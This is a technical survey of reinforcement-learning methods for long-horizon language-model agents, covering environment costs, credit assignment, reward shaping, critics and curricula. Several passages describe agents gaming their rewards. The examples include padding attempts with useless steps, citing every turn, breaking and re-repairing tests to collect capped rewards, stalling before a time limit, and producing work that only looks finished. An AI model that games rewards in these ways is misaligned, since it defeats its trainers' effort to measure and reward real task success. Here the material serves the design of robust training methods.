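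Early in 2026, Barber and Denain found that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 and that a few cost as much as $20,000. The top of the usual range is close to what Mechanize predicted. A developer that pays $2,000 for a task and makes 320 attempts at it spends $6.25 per attempt on the task itself. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves, and one person said that a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

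Barber and Denain conclude that AI companies still spend far more on computation than on environments. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while projections put OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development at about $19 billion in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the companies differ in size and the second figure covers much more than reinforcement learning.

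Automation could keep the cost of environments low. DeepSeek has agents build environments for other agents, and the KAT-Coder team generated millions of candidate tasks and kept over 100,000. But the recorded attempts at those tasks averaged only 15 tool calls, so they don't show that developers can generate month-long projects as cheaply.

### When the environment costs more than the model

Amazon's figures give a rough idea of when the environment would cost more than the model. The table keeps the same 3.3 to 3.75 sandbox-hours per GPU-hour and changes only the equipment each agent works with:

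| Equipment for each agent | Price per hour | Cost relative to the model's GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 processors and 8 GiB of memory | $0.10–0.20 | 1.6–3.7% |
| A whole 96-processor machine | $4.75 | 78–89% |
| One B200 GPU | $20 | 3.3–3.75 times |
| Eight B200 GPUs | $161 | 26–30 times |

Amazon was training a fairly small model, with 35 billion parameters. A larger one would need more GPU time for each hour of an agent's work, which would lower all the percentages.

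An ordinary sandbox could also cost more than the model if the agent spent nearly all its time waiting for slow programs. At Amazon's prices, the agent would have to wait roughly 25 to 80 minutes for every minute the model spent writing. If the agent were waiting for an outside event instead, the system could suspend the sandbox and avoid most of the cost.

If the environment does become the larger cost, it may pay to use a bigger model. Hilton and colleagues write the total cost of training as proportional to

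(N + N_e) × E

where N is the size of the model, N_e is the size of a model that would cost as much to run as the environment, and E is the number of interactions. Suppose each agent has its own B200 and the environment costs 3.5 times as much as the model. Doubling the size of the model then raises the cost of each interaction by only 22%, so it saves money if the larger model needs at least 18% fewer interactions. Hilton and colleagues conclude that it is usually inefficient to use a model much cheaper to run than its environment, at least when training from scratch. The rule may not hold as well for language models that have already had extensive pretraining.

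For most software tasks, computation for the model will probably remain the larger cost even when episodes last many hours. The environment is likely to cost more than the model when agents run large experiments, and grading can cost more when experts have to judge each attempt. AI research tasks can require both large experiments and expert grading.

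## Finding which steps deserve credit

Suppose an agent spends 50 turns on a software bug, and 49 of them are sound. It opens the right file in turn 12 and writes a correct fix in turn 30. In turn 41 it edits another function and breaks two passing tests, so the attempt fails. If half of the attempts in its group succeed, GRPO gives every turn of this one an advantage of −1, including turns 12 and 30.

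This misplaced credit averages out over enough attempts, because successful ones also include the search and the repair. Actions that matter less take more attempts. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, but 60% of those that include a certain action do. Each attempt then gives the action an advantage of +1 or −1, and these average +0.2. That average is two standard errors above zero after about 100 attempts with the action. If the action raises the success rate only to 51%, it takes about 10,000. The same attempts can provide evidence about many actions at once, but one *MirrorCode* run cost $251, and 10,000 attempts at that price would cost $2.5 million.

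Agents can also learn bad habits from noisy credit. Zhang describes an "echo trap", in which agents trained with one grade per attempt end up repeating the same safe actions. His survey lists 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, for assigning credit more precisely in language models.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO, a method from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), searches a group of attempts for states that several of them reached. It then compares what happened after each action taken there:

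step advantage = (later reward − average for that state) / standard deviation for that state

Later rewards count for less, so an action that leads to quick success scores higher than one that leads to slow success. In an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, several attempts reached the same page of results. GiGPO ranked choosing the first item above choosing the second, and both above going to the next page.

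GiGPO adds this comparison to the advantage for the whole attempt. If another attempt at the software bug had reached the state ours was in before turn 41, made a safer edit and succeeded, the careless edit would score lower in the comparison. GiGPO needs no extra attempts or second model. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model achieved a success rate of 90.8% when trained with GiGPO, compared with 77.6% with GRPO.

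The results are much weaker on realistic tasks, where attempts rarely reach the same state twice. In *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), GiGPO solved 58.4% of SWE-bench Verified and GRPO solved 58.2%. When Yin and colleagues trained a small model to do web research, GiGPO scored 13.3% on the GAIA benchmark, compared with 34.3% for GRPO. Matches can also be misleading, because two agents may be looking at the same file when one of them has already broken something elsewhere.

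A training system that can restore the agent's computer to an earlier state can compare the agent's action with an alternative from the same point. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose up to four turns in each attempt, favouring uncertain ones that change files. They try a different action at each and let the agent finish from there. The original action's credit is the original attempt's final result minus the replay's. If the original attempt fails (0) and a different edit in turn 41 leads to success (1), the careless edit gets 0 − 1 = −1.

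But a replay from turn 30 also gives the agent another chance to avoid the mistake in turn 41. The agent may succeed even if its new repair is no better than the old one, and the old repair would then get −1 as well, even though it was sound. These errors average out only over many replays.

With a 14-billion-parameter model and at most 50 turns, replays raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 36.4% with GRPO to 41.7%, but took 71% more GPU time. When Li and colleagues gave GRPO as much time on the same hardware, it ran 37,824 attempts instead of 24,000 and reached only 36.7%. This is good evidence that assigning credit more finely can be a better use of computation than running more attempts. In a smaller test, though, the advantage disappeared when each replay took four times as much computation. On a long task, a replay from an early turn could take hours.

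### Judging actions in hindsight

An action that mattered should look more likely once one knows that the attempt succeeded. Hindsight methods measure this with a ratio:

ρ = P(action | state, success) / P(action | state)

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. If an action raises the chance from 20% to 60%, the ratio is 3.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method that estimates the ratio with the agent's own model. HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and computes the probability the model then assigns to each action in the attempt. It divides each probability by the average for all actions in that attempt, multiplies the reward by the result, and adds the product to the usual GRPO advantage.

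The average is a crude substitute for the probability of the same action without hindsight. For example, if the task names a file, the model might be 90% likely to open it whether or not it knows the outcome, so the true ratio is 1. But if the average for the attempt is 60%, HCAPO's estimate is 90/60, or 1.5, and the obvious action gets extra credit.

Because the ratio multiplies the reward, it also has no effect on an attempt with a reward of 0. HCAPO therefore can't distinguish the careless edit from the 49 sound turns in our failed attempt. It helps by giving important turns more credit when they appear in successful attempts.

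HCAPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. These gains are only slightly larger than GiGPO's, and Tan and colleagues took the figures for GRPO and GiGPO from earlier papers. Computing the hindsight probabilities took 8.3% of training time, since the model only has to process finished attempts. The agent also learned to waste fewer actions, averaging 5.8 steps per WebShop attempt, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. But these attempts are very short, which makes it fairly easy to see how an action relates to the outcome.

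### Using the model's own signals

GACA, from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the model's uncertainty to decide how far to rely on GiGPO's comparison in each turn. It measures how improbable the model found its own response, then divides by the average for the attempt to get a score c. The comparison gets a weight of

min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

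and the advantage for the whole attempt gets the rest. In an average turn, c is 1 and the comparison provides 75% of the credit. In a turn with twice the average score, it provides all of it. The calculation takes 0.09 seconds of a training step that lasts about 372 seconds.

GACA reached 96.9% on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Comparing this with the published GRPO score of 72.8% for that model overstates GACA's benefit, because using only the advantage for the whole attempt gave 85.9% in GACA's own training setup. The best mixture with fixed weights gave 93.1%, so adapting the weights added about 4 points. The reported 96.9% is the best score from 60 scheduled evaluations during the training run.

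Self-Credit relies on the agent to identify its own important turns. When its context fills up, the agent writes a summary and cites the turns that provided the key evidence. Yin and colleagues then check these citations against the other attempts in the group:

- If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite similar turns, those turns get the largest boost.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite them, they get no boost.
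- If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite them, they get an extra penalty.

For search agents, two turns count as similar if their searches return mostly the same documents. In a failed attempt, the weights can increase the penalty on a turn but never reduce it, so the 49 sound turns would still get the full −1. Credit from successful attempts would have to offset that penalty.

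On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of search over a fixed collection of documents, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% when trained with Self-Credit and 33.3% with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% and 27.7%. Training with summaries but no citations gave 36.9% for the larger model and 32.1% for the smaller, so some of the gain came from the summaries. The test had only 83 questions, so each was worth 1.2 percentage points. Self-Credit needs no extra attempts, but its agents used 38 to 39 turns per question, compared with 11 to 13 for GRPO's, so each attempt probably took more compute.

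An agent could game this system by citing everything. The comparison between attempts is meant to prevent that, and it seems very important. When Yin and colleagues removed the penalty for turns that only failed attempts cited, the smaller model searched excessively, often failed to commit to an answer, and scored 26.5%, below GRPO.

### Process reward models

A process reward model is a separate model that learns to grade individual steps. One way to train it is to run several continuations from each step of a solution and record how many reach the right answer. This is practical for maths, but for an agent every continuation requires running the environment again.

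Another approach, which takes less compute, is to have a language model grade the agent's work against a rubric written for the task. SWE-TRACE does this for software bugs. In Li and colleagues' tests with the 14-billion-parameter model, it raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 36.4% to 39.1% and took 24% more GPU time than GRPO. Cui and colleagues found a similar gain, from 58.2% to 60.5%, in attempts that averaged 117 turns.

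Step grades can be unfair even when the grader has the right answer. Suppose our agent spent turns 13 to 20 ruling out a plausible cause of the bug. A grader that has seen the solution may mark those turns as wasted, although checking was sensible given the information the agent had. Zhang notes that most methods do not separate bad decisions from missing information.

The main objection to these rewards is that agents can game them. If a trainer adds up the grades for all steps, the agent can raise the total with harmless but useless steps. Suppose 49 turns score 0.9 each and the careless edit scores 0.1, for a total of 44.2. Ten more turns of tidy file-reading would raise the total to 53.2, although the attempt still fails. PURE, a method for mathematical reasoning that Zhang describes, bases credit on the lowest-scoring step still to come. Adding useless steps doesn't help, because the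 lowest score is still 0.1. But the agent can still gain by finding a bad step that the grader scores highly.

### Paying for milestones

Software tests can provide partial credit without a learned grader. In SWE-MILE, Cui and colleagues track two kinds of progress on a software bug. One is the share of the relevant files that the agent has seen. The other starts from the share of target tests the agent has fixed, and loses points if tests that used to pass now fail:

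test progress = share fixed − 0.1 (if anything broke) − 0.5 × share broken

One method defines potential as 0.05 times file progress plus 0.2 times test progress. Each turn earns the change in potential it causes, plus a small share of later changes. The method adds this credit to an advantage based on the final result, calculated as the attempt's grade minus the average grade of the other attempts.

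Suppose that our bug involves one relevant file, four failing tests and 100 passing ones, and that four of the eight attempts succeed. The final result alone gives each turn of our failed attempt −0.57. With milestones, the credit is:

| Turn | Event | Change in potential | Total credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Agent opens the relevant file | +0.05 | −0.52 |
| 29 | Last turn before the repair | 0 | −0.54 |
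| 30 | Repair fixes all four tests | +0.20 | −0.37 |
| 41 | Careless edit breaks two tests | −0.022 | −0.59 |
| 50 | Agent finishes | 0 | −0.57 |

The repair still gets negative credit, though less than before. In a successful attempt it would get +0.77, so it averages +0.2 over equal numbers of successes and failures, whereas under GRPO it would average zero. It would also get +0.2 if all eight attempts failed, a case in which GRPO provides no training signal. But the edit that ruined the attempt gets only about 4% more blame than a neutral turn, because it broke just two tests. Larger weights would increase this difference, but Cui and colleagues found that performance fell when the weights were too large.

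SWE-MILE scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for GRPO, and its attempts took 82 turns instead of 114. On NL2Repo-Bench, where the agent writes a whole repository, it scored 33.1%, compared with 28.0% for GRPO. Without the milestones, the method scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified, so the milestones account for most of the gain there.

To measure progress during an attempt, the system repeats the agent's edits in a second sandbox and runs the tests there while the agent keeps working. In training, these checks ran about four times per attempt and took about 36 seconds in total, but they delayed the end of the attempt by only 2 seconds. Each test run took about 7 seconds, so the checks would take much longer on a large project whose tests take an hour.

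*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) uses events in ALFWorld, such as picking up or heating an object, as milestones. Where no such events are available, *MileGPO* (2026) infers milestones from states that recur in successful attempts. Its results show that this can add noise unless the method also checks that a milestone predicts progress, since successful attempts contain many incidental steps.

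### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding an agent for changes in potential removes the incentive for one kind of gaming. If the agent received +0.2 every time it repaired a test, it could collect reward indefinitely by breaking and repairing the same test. When the reward is the change in potential, the agent loses as much by breaking the test as it gains by repairing it.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved a more general result in 1999. Give every state a potential Φ, and pay the agent γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) at each step, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With no discount, γ is 1 and the payments over an attempt add up to

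(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀

When the shaping rewards from an attempt are added up, all the potentials between the first and last cancel. Every attempt at a task starts with the same potential, Φ₀, so if the trainer also sets the final potential of every attempt to zero, the total shaping reward is the same whatever the agent does. The policy with the best average grade therefore stays the best. The shaping rewards can still speed up learning because the agent gets them before the final grade.

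SWE-MILE borrows this idea but doesn't meet all its conditions, because the agent keeps its potential at the end. Suppose one policy completes 50% of its tasks and repairs none of the target tests in the rest, while another completes 48% and repairs 95% of the target tests in the rest. If the reward is the final grade plus 0.2 times the fraction of target tests repaired, the first policy averages 0.60 and the second 0.67. Training on that reward would favour the policy that completes fewer tasks.

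For whole repositories, Cui and colleagues also cap the number of tests that count in one turn at 3 gained or 6 lost. With these caps, the rewards and penalties for repairing and breaking tests no longer cancel. An agent could break nine tests in one turn for −6, then repair them three at a time for +9, gaining 3 without making progress. It would have to discover this by chance, and it would still be rewarded for finishing the repository.

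*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) addresses the same problem in long reasoning tasks. Its method rewards a model for reaching intermediate results from a reference solution, even if no attempt reaches the final answer. Training directly on these rewards can produce a policy that does worse on the final grade, so the method corrects the rewards to make the best policies the same as those under the final grade.

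Most learned rewards have no such guarantee, because a process reward model gives each step its own score and those scores don't cancel. A trainer can instead train a model to estimate progress and reward the agent for each increase in that estimate, as SPA-RL does. The rewards then add up to the final estimate minus the first. If the final estimate is too high for some failed attempts, the agent is rewarded for work that merely looks finished. Training pushes the agent towards such errors, which may be hard to notice. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress.

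### How the methods compare

The table collects the main results, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B):

| Method | Benchmark | Turns per attempt | GRPO | With the method | Extra computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GiGPO (7B) | ALFWorld | up to 50 | 77.6% | 90.8% | no extra attempts or models |
| HCAPO (7B) | WebShop | 6 to 8 | 66.1% | 73.8% | 8.3% of training time |
| GACA (1.5B) | ALFWorld | up to 50 | 72.8% (85.9% in its own setup) | 96.9% | about 0.02% of training time |
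| Self-Credit (32B) | BrowseComp-Plus | 39 | 33.3% | 47.0% | three times as many turns |
| SWE-TRACE (14B) | SWE-bench Verified | up to 50 | 36.4% | 39.1% | 24% more GPU time |
| Counterfactual Rollout Replay (14B) | SWE-bench Verified | up to 50 | 36.4% | 41.7% | 71% more GPU time |
| SWE-MILE | SWE-bench Verified | 82 | 58.2% | 63.8% | extra sandbox and test runs |

The gains on software tasks are smaller than those on ALFWorld, but they are more relevant to long tasks. This table should not be used to rank the methods, because the models, tasks and training budgets differ. Comparisons within papers are often uneven too. In Zhang's audit of 42 papers, only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget of the methods they compared, and only 10 repeated the training to measure how much results varied.

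Adding SWE-TRACE's rubrics to replays raised Li and colleagues' score from 41.7% to 44.9%, so the two kinds of credit seem to provide partly different information.

### From a hundred turns to thousands

Zhang writes that researchers had evaluated credit assignment methods on trajectories of 5 to 30 turns. The search and software tests above run longer, to around 40 to 120 turns, although SWE-MILE's training attempts averaged only 47. None of these tests extends to thousands of turns, and several of the methods have features that could cause problems at that length.

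Exact matches between states should become rarer as attempts diverge. Four replays cover 8% of the turns in a 50-turn attempt but 0.2% in a 2,000-turn one, so the system would have to be much better at guessing which turns matter. A hindsight method would have to judge how an early action relates to an outcome thousands of turns later, and the whole attempt probably wouldn't fit in its context window.

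Milestones don't depend on repeated states, and a longer project may have more of them. But SWE-MILE gives little credit to the earlier decisions that made a milestone possible. A turn gets 18% of the reward for a milestone reached in the next turn, and about 0.1% for one reached 50 turns later. If an agent chooses a poor software design in turn 10 and the problems appear in turn 500, only the final grade penalizes that choice. Passing credit further back would reach the design decision, but also hundreds of unrelated turns in between, which would bring back much of the noise that step-level credit is supposed to remove.

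## Learning from parts of an episode

Even with finer credit assignment, the trainer has to run each episode to the end and wait for its grade. A developer can save some of that time and compute by stopping episodes early, starting them partway through the task, or training a critic to predict the grade before it arrives.

### Stopping early

If a task takes 12 hours, stopping every attempt after two hours cuts the cost to about a sixth. The trainer then has to decide how to grade unfinished work.

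Treating an unfinished attempt as a failure teaches the agent to hurry. Suppose a quick approach always finishes in time and succeeds in 40% of attempts. A careful approach would succeed in 70% if given enough time, but only half of its attempts finish before the limit. If the rest count as failures, the careful approach scores 35%, so training favours the quick one.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes this problem in maths training. At the start of training, about 40% of responses ran past the 8,000-token limit, so the system cut them off and gave them a reward of 0. The model could raise its score just by exceeding the limit less often. Its accuracy on the responses it finished improved only after about 100 updates.

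Penalising unfinished attempts makes sense if users will impose the same time limit. Otherwise, the trainer can leave those attempts out of the update. But then a failed attempt makes the agent's actions less probable, while an attempt that runs out of time has no effect, so an agent that is about to fail does better by stalling.

A grader that gives partial credit can score whatever the agent has produced by the time limit. This works better for a research project with many separate requirements than for a bug that the agent has either fixed or not.

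### KLong's lengthening time limits

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine learning papers. The model reads a paper, writes the code and runs experiments, which can take more than 12 hours and involve far more text than fits in its context window. Another model grades the code against a detailed rubric.

The training began with imitation. Liu and his co-authors recorded thousands of attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and split each into overlapping pieces short enough for the context window. Every piece starts with the task and the part where the agent reads the paper, followed by a later stretch of the work. Because the stretches overlap, each begins with some of the recent history.

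They then used reinforcement learning with a two-hour time limit, later raised to four hours and then six. They split these attempts in the same way and graded the code that existed when time ran out. Because the attempts all reached the limit together, the grader received many requests at once while the chips that generate attempts sat idle. The system used this idle time to start attempts for the next update.

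| Training completed | Score on PaperBench |
| --- | --- |
| General training only | 38.6 |
| Imitation of split attempts | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Most of the gain came from imitation, which also lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. The final model still scored below the 69.8 of the model it had imitated. Reinforcement learning added 6.7 points without running any attempt for the full 12 hours. The stage with the longest limit had the largest gain, but each stage continued from the previous one, so extra training may explain part of the improvement.

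The benefit on other tasks was small. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.8% to 62.8%, and the model solved 8 of 48 hard terminal tasks, up from 7.

Grading unfinished work also creates a bias towards progress that is visible early. An agent that spends two hours preparing its data carefully may score lower than one that has written a rough version of everything. Letting the agent work longer before grading reduces this bias, but it also uses more of the compute that early stopping was meant to save.

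### Starting near the end

In a reverse curriculum, the agent starts near the end of a successful trajectory. Once it can reliably finish from there, the trainer moves the starting point earlier.

Take a combination lock with 100 steps and 10 actions at each, which an agent acting at random would need about 10^100 attempts to open. If the agent starts one step from the end, it needs about 10. The trainer then moves it back a step. The agent already knows the last action, so it again needs about 10 attempts to find the missing one. Repeating this for all 100 steps takes about

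10 × 100 = 1,000 attempts

With A actions and H steps, the search takes about A × H attempts instead of A^H. This assumes that the agent learns each action from one success and never forgets the actions for later steps. In practice each stage takes more attempts, but the total still grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. About one attempt in ten succeeds at each new stage, so 57% of GRPO's groups of eight attempts would provide a training signal.

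The attempts are also shorter, but this matters less. If the starting point moves back at a steady rate, the average attempt is about half the full length, so the total number of steps grows with H² while the number of attempts grows with H.

Carlos Florensa and colleagues introduced a version of this method for robots in 2017. Their version found starting positions by taking random actions from the goal. In 2018, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen used one recorded human game to train an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. Go-Explore, a method from Uber, did not need a human recording. It saved promising states, returned to them and explored further until it found a good trajectory, then trained a policy by starting near the end of that trajectory.

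### A reverse curriculum for language agents

*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) applied the idea to language agents. A plain reverse curriculum has two weaknesses. Attempts get longer as the starting point moves earlier in the task, so the final reward again has to cover many actions. The agent also practises mostly in situations close to the recorded trajectory.

One method addresses the credit problem by splitting each attempt at a task into an opening and a finish. The agent makes eight short openings from the current starting point, then tries to finish the task twice from each distinct situation they reach. An opening gets credit for the success rate from the situation it reached, minus the average over all eight openings. A finish gets credit for its own result, minus the result of the other finish from the same situation.

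Suppose an agent produces eight openings and tries to finish the task twice from the end of each. Both attempts succeed after four of the openings, and only one succeeds after each of the other four. The average success rate is 75%, so the better openings get +0.25 and the others −0.25. Where one attempt succeeds and the other fails, the successful finish gets +1 and the failed one −1. The trainer can therefore tell a poor opening from a poor finish.

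To broaden the agent's experience, a later forward stage starts from the beginning of the task and lets the agent choose its own route. This seems to be needed because, during the reverse stage, the average number of different situations reached by eight openings fell from 4.1 to 2.2. It rose to 6.7 early in the forward stage and later settled at 4.9.

The table gives success rates for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

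| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| *Depth Before Breadth* | 90.1% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |

The GRPO and GiGPO figures come from earlier work, so Du and colleagues' own comparison on WebShop better shows what each part contributes. The smaller model reached 68.8% with the reverse stage alone and 74.7% with the forward stage added. Splitting the credit in both stages raised this to 80.2%.

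These attempts had limits of 50 turns on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop, so they don't show that the method works over thousands of turns. The method also requires an environment that the trainer can restore partway through a task. Snapshots make this easy for most software, but not for work that depends on other people or live services.

The larger obstacle is finding a successful trajectory. It could come from a person, a stronger model or a lucky attempt. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts could use that success as the basis for many shorter attempts. If no person or model has completed the task, the trainer has no trajectory to work back from.

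### Predicting the grade with a critic

A critic, which predicts the final reward, can provide a training signal without a finished attempt or a successful example. If its prediction rises after an action, the action probably helped.

The critic's prediction for situation s is V(s). After the agent acts, receives any reward r and reaches a new situation s′, the temporal-difference target is

r + γV(s′)

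where γ is the discount. This gives a new estimate of the value of s, using what happened in one step and a prediction of the rest. Training on such a prediction instead of waiting for the actual reward is called bootstrapping. The difference between the new estimate and the old one is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these differences, giving less weight to later ones:

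A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the trainer relies on the critic. If there is no discount, setting λ to 0 makes an action's credit the immediate change in the critic's prediction, plus any reward. When λ is 1, the later predictions cancel, and the credit is the final reward minus the prediction before the action.

Take the agent that repaired a bug and then broke something else, and treat its work as four actions:

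| Event | Critic's prediction | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the right file | 0.5 → 0.6 | +0.10 | +0.04 | −0.50 |
| Repairs the bug | 0.6 → 0.8 | +0.20 | −0.13 | −0.60 |
| Makes a careless edit | 0.8 → 0.3 | −0.50 | −0.65 | −0.80 |
| Finishes and fails | 0.3 → actual reward of 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

With λ at 0, the repair gets positive credit even though the attempt failed. But if the critic had still predicted 0.8 after the careless edit, despite the broken tests, the edit would have got no negative credit and the last action would have got −0.8 instead. More attempts would not correct this if the critic made the same mistake every time.

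A consistent error like this is called bias, and random variation between attempts is called variance. Suppose an action raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, and a critic's estimate of this effect is always 5 points too low. An estimate from final grades has a typical error of about 50 points divided by the square root of the number of attempts. After 25 attempts that error is 10 points, so the critic is more accurate. The two are equally accurate after 100 attempts, and after 400 the estimate from grades is more accurate, with a typical error of 2.5 points.

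The choice of λ matters more in long episodes. If λ is 0.95 for each token, a difference 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its full value. In a million-token episode, the final grade would have almost no direct effect on early actions. Some systems therefore bring λ closer to 1 as episodes lengthen.

### Dropping critics and bringing them back

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) explains that most open-source developers stopped using critics after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO. A critic is large and complicates the training system, and its predictions are unreliable. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that a critic's predictions are badly biased on long tasks where the only reward comes at the end.

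But GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* introduces SAO, which uses one attempt per task and compares the result with a critic's prediction. On SWE-bench Verified, SAO raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, while an improved version of GRPO reached 27.0%. Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2.

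SAO needs a carefully trained critic. The team trained it extensively before reinforcement learning began, then updated it twice for each update to the policy. With only one critic update, the score on a hard maths test fell from 74.8% to 69.8%. They also kept the critic's attention layers fixed, because training them made it unstable. Ross Taylor of General Reasoning said at an AI Engineer event that his former team at Meta had also started its critic from a model that could already predict whether an answer was correct.

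*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on search and office automation tasks. On the automation tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method, which uses a critic, and 4.3% with GRPO. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 14.2% with PPO and 5.0% with GRPO. The critic did not help on GAIA, where the smaller model scored 31.7% with PPO and 33.9% with GRPO.

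In one search agent's attempts, about 90% of the variation in the critic's predictions was between turns. Ren and colleagues therefore passed credit from turn to turn before dividing it among the tokens. This raised the smaller model's score on BrowseComp-Plus to 48.1%, from 40.9% with PPO. When every token in a turn got the same credit, the score was only 41.8%, so dividing credit within turns still mattered.

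Experiments by Wei and his co-authors show when a critic is worth training. Across more than 1,200 training runs, they varied the number of attempts per update. PPO usually did better with few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew, as the example of bias and variance would suggest. GRPO needed more attempts to catch up when episodes were longer. On a simulated pendulum with 5-step episodes, it needed 4 attempts per update to overtake a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic. It needed 256 attempts with 25 steps and 65,536 with 200 steps.

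Wei and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on terminal tasks of up to 64 turns. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, the methods performed about equally well and GRPO used 18–29% less computation. They trained each version only once, and their critics could see the hidden tests, which may not be possible on every task. Their GPU figures also leave out the sandboxes, which would add to the cost of running more attempts.

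PPO still had an advantage at 512 attempts per update, the number Alibaba used for its much longer repository attempts. This makes critics look promising for very long tasks, if their predictions stay accurate.

### Updating before the episode ends

Most of these systems still wait for an attempt to finish before learning from it. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a system that learns from unfinished attempts. It allows maths responses of up to 24,000 tokens but generates them 8,000 tokens at a time. After each stretch, it updates the policy using the critic's predictions, then resumes the unfinished responses. It matched ordinary PPO's score in 60% less wall-clock time.

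Credit is least reliable just before the cut, because it depends almost entirely on the critic's latest prediction. The ByteDance system can leave those tokens out until it has generated more of the response. *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (2023) recommends a similar rule for agents in general.

A critic also helps when a time limit ends an attempt for good. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that the trainer should add the critic's prediction of future reward at the cut, instead of treating the cut as a real ending. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this raised simulated walking robots' total reward by about 10–20%. The same method could reduce a language agent's incentive to hurry.

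The critic can learn from its own later predictions instead of waiting for a final grade, but errors can then build up. Suppose it predicts success on a scale from 0 (certain failure) to 1 (certain success), and each prediction copies the next one with an error of 0.001 in the same direction. A prediction 500 steps from the end would be wrong by 0.5. If each prediction instead copied the one 50 steps later with the same error, the error would be added only ten times, for a total of 0.01.

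Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this on combination locks with 256 to 4,096 steps. They trained one critic on the prediction one step ahead and another on the prediction 64 steps ahead. Both matched their immediate targets about equally well, but the one-step critic was much further from the true values, especially at steps far from the end. Making the network larger or changing the learning rate helped little.

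They found a similar problem when training simulated robots from up to a billion recorded steps. Four standard methods failed on the hardest task, moving eight cubes, and a network up to 35 times as large did not solve it. Looking several steps ahead often helped, as did having one policy choose intermediate goals for another to reach. Only methods that combined both ideas made meaningful progress on all four tasks, and none mastered them all.

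These experiments used fixed recordings and no language models, so they don't show how quickly errors would build up in a language agent's critic. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves that in some problems, shortening the horizon removes information needed to identify the best policy.

Language-model developers often keep errors from accumulating by training the critic directly on final grades. ByteDance does this even though its policy learns from unfinished responses. But a critic trained this way can learn only from complete episodes. If an episode lasts a month, the policy can learn during that month, but the critic guiding it can be trained only on grades from earlier attempts or shorter tasks.

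## Splitting long tasks into separately trained parts

Developers can also use hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a long task so that most of the learning happens in short episodes. Suppose a 1,000-step task is split into 20 parts of 50 steps each. A planner decides what each part should be and gives it to a worker. The planner makes 20 decisions, and each worker has a 50-step episode with its own grade.

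If success depends on a few decisions among many, an agent that gets one grade for 1,000 steps needs about 20 times as many attempts to learn which decisions mattered as a worker that gets one grade for 50 steps.

Short parts also succeed more often than the whole task. If each of 20 parts succeeds 70% of the time, the whole task succeeds in only 0.08% of attempts, and fewer than 1% of GRPO's groups of eight attempts would contain a success. If the groups instead attempted a single part, 94% of them would contain both successes and failures. Once training has raised the workers' success rate to 97% per part, the whole task succeeds 54% of the time, which is close to ideal for training the planner.

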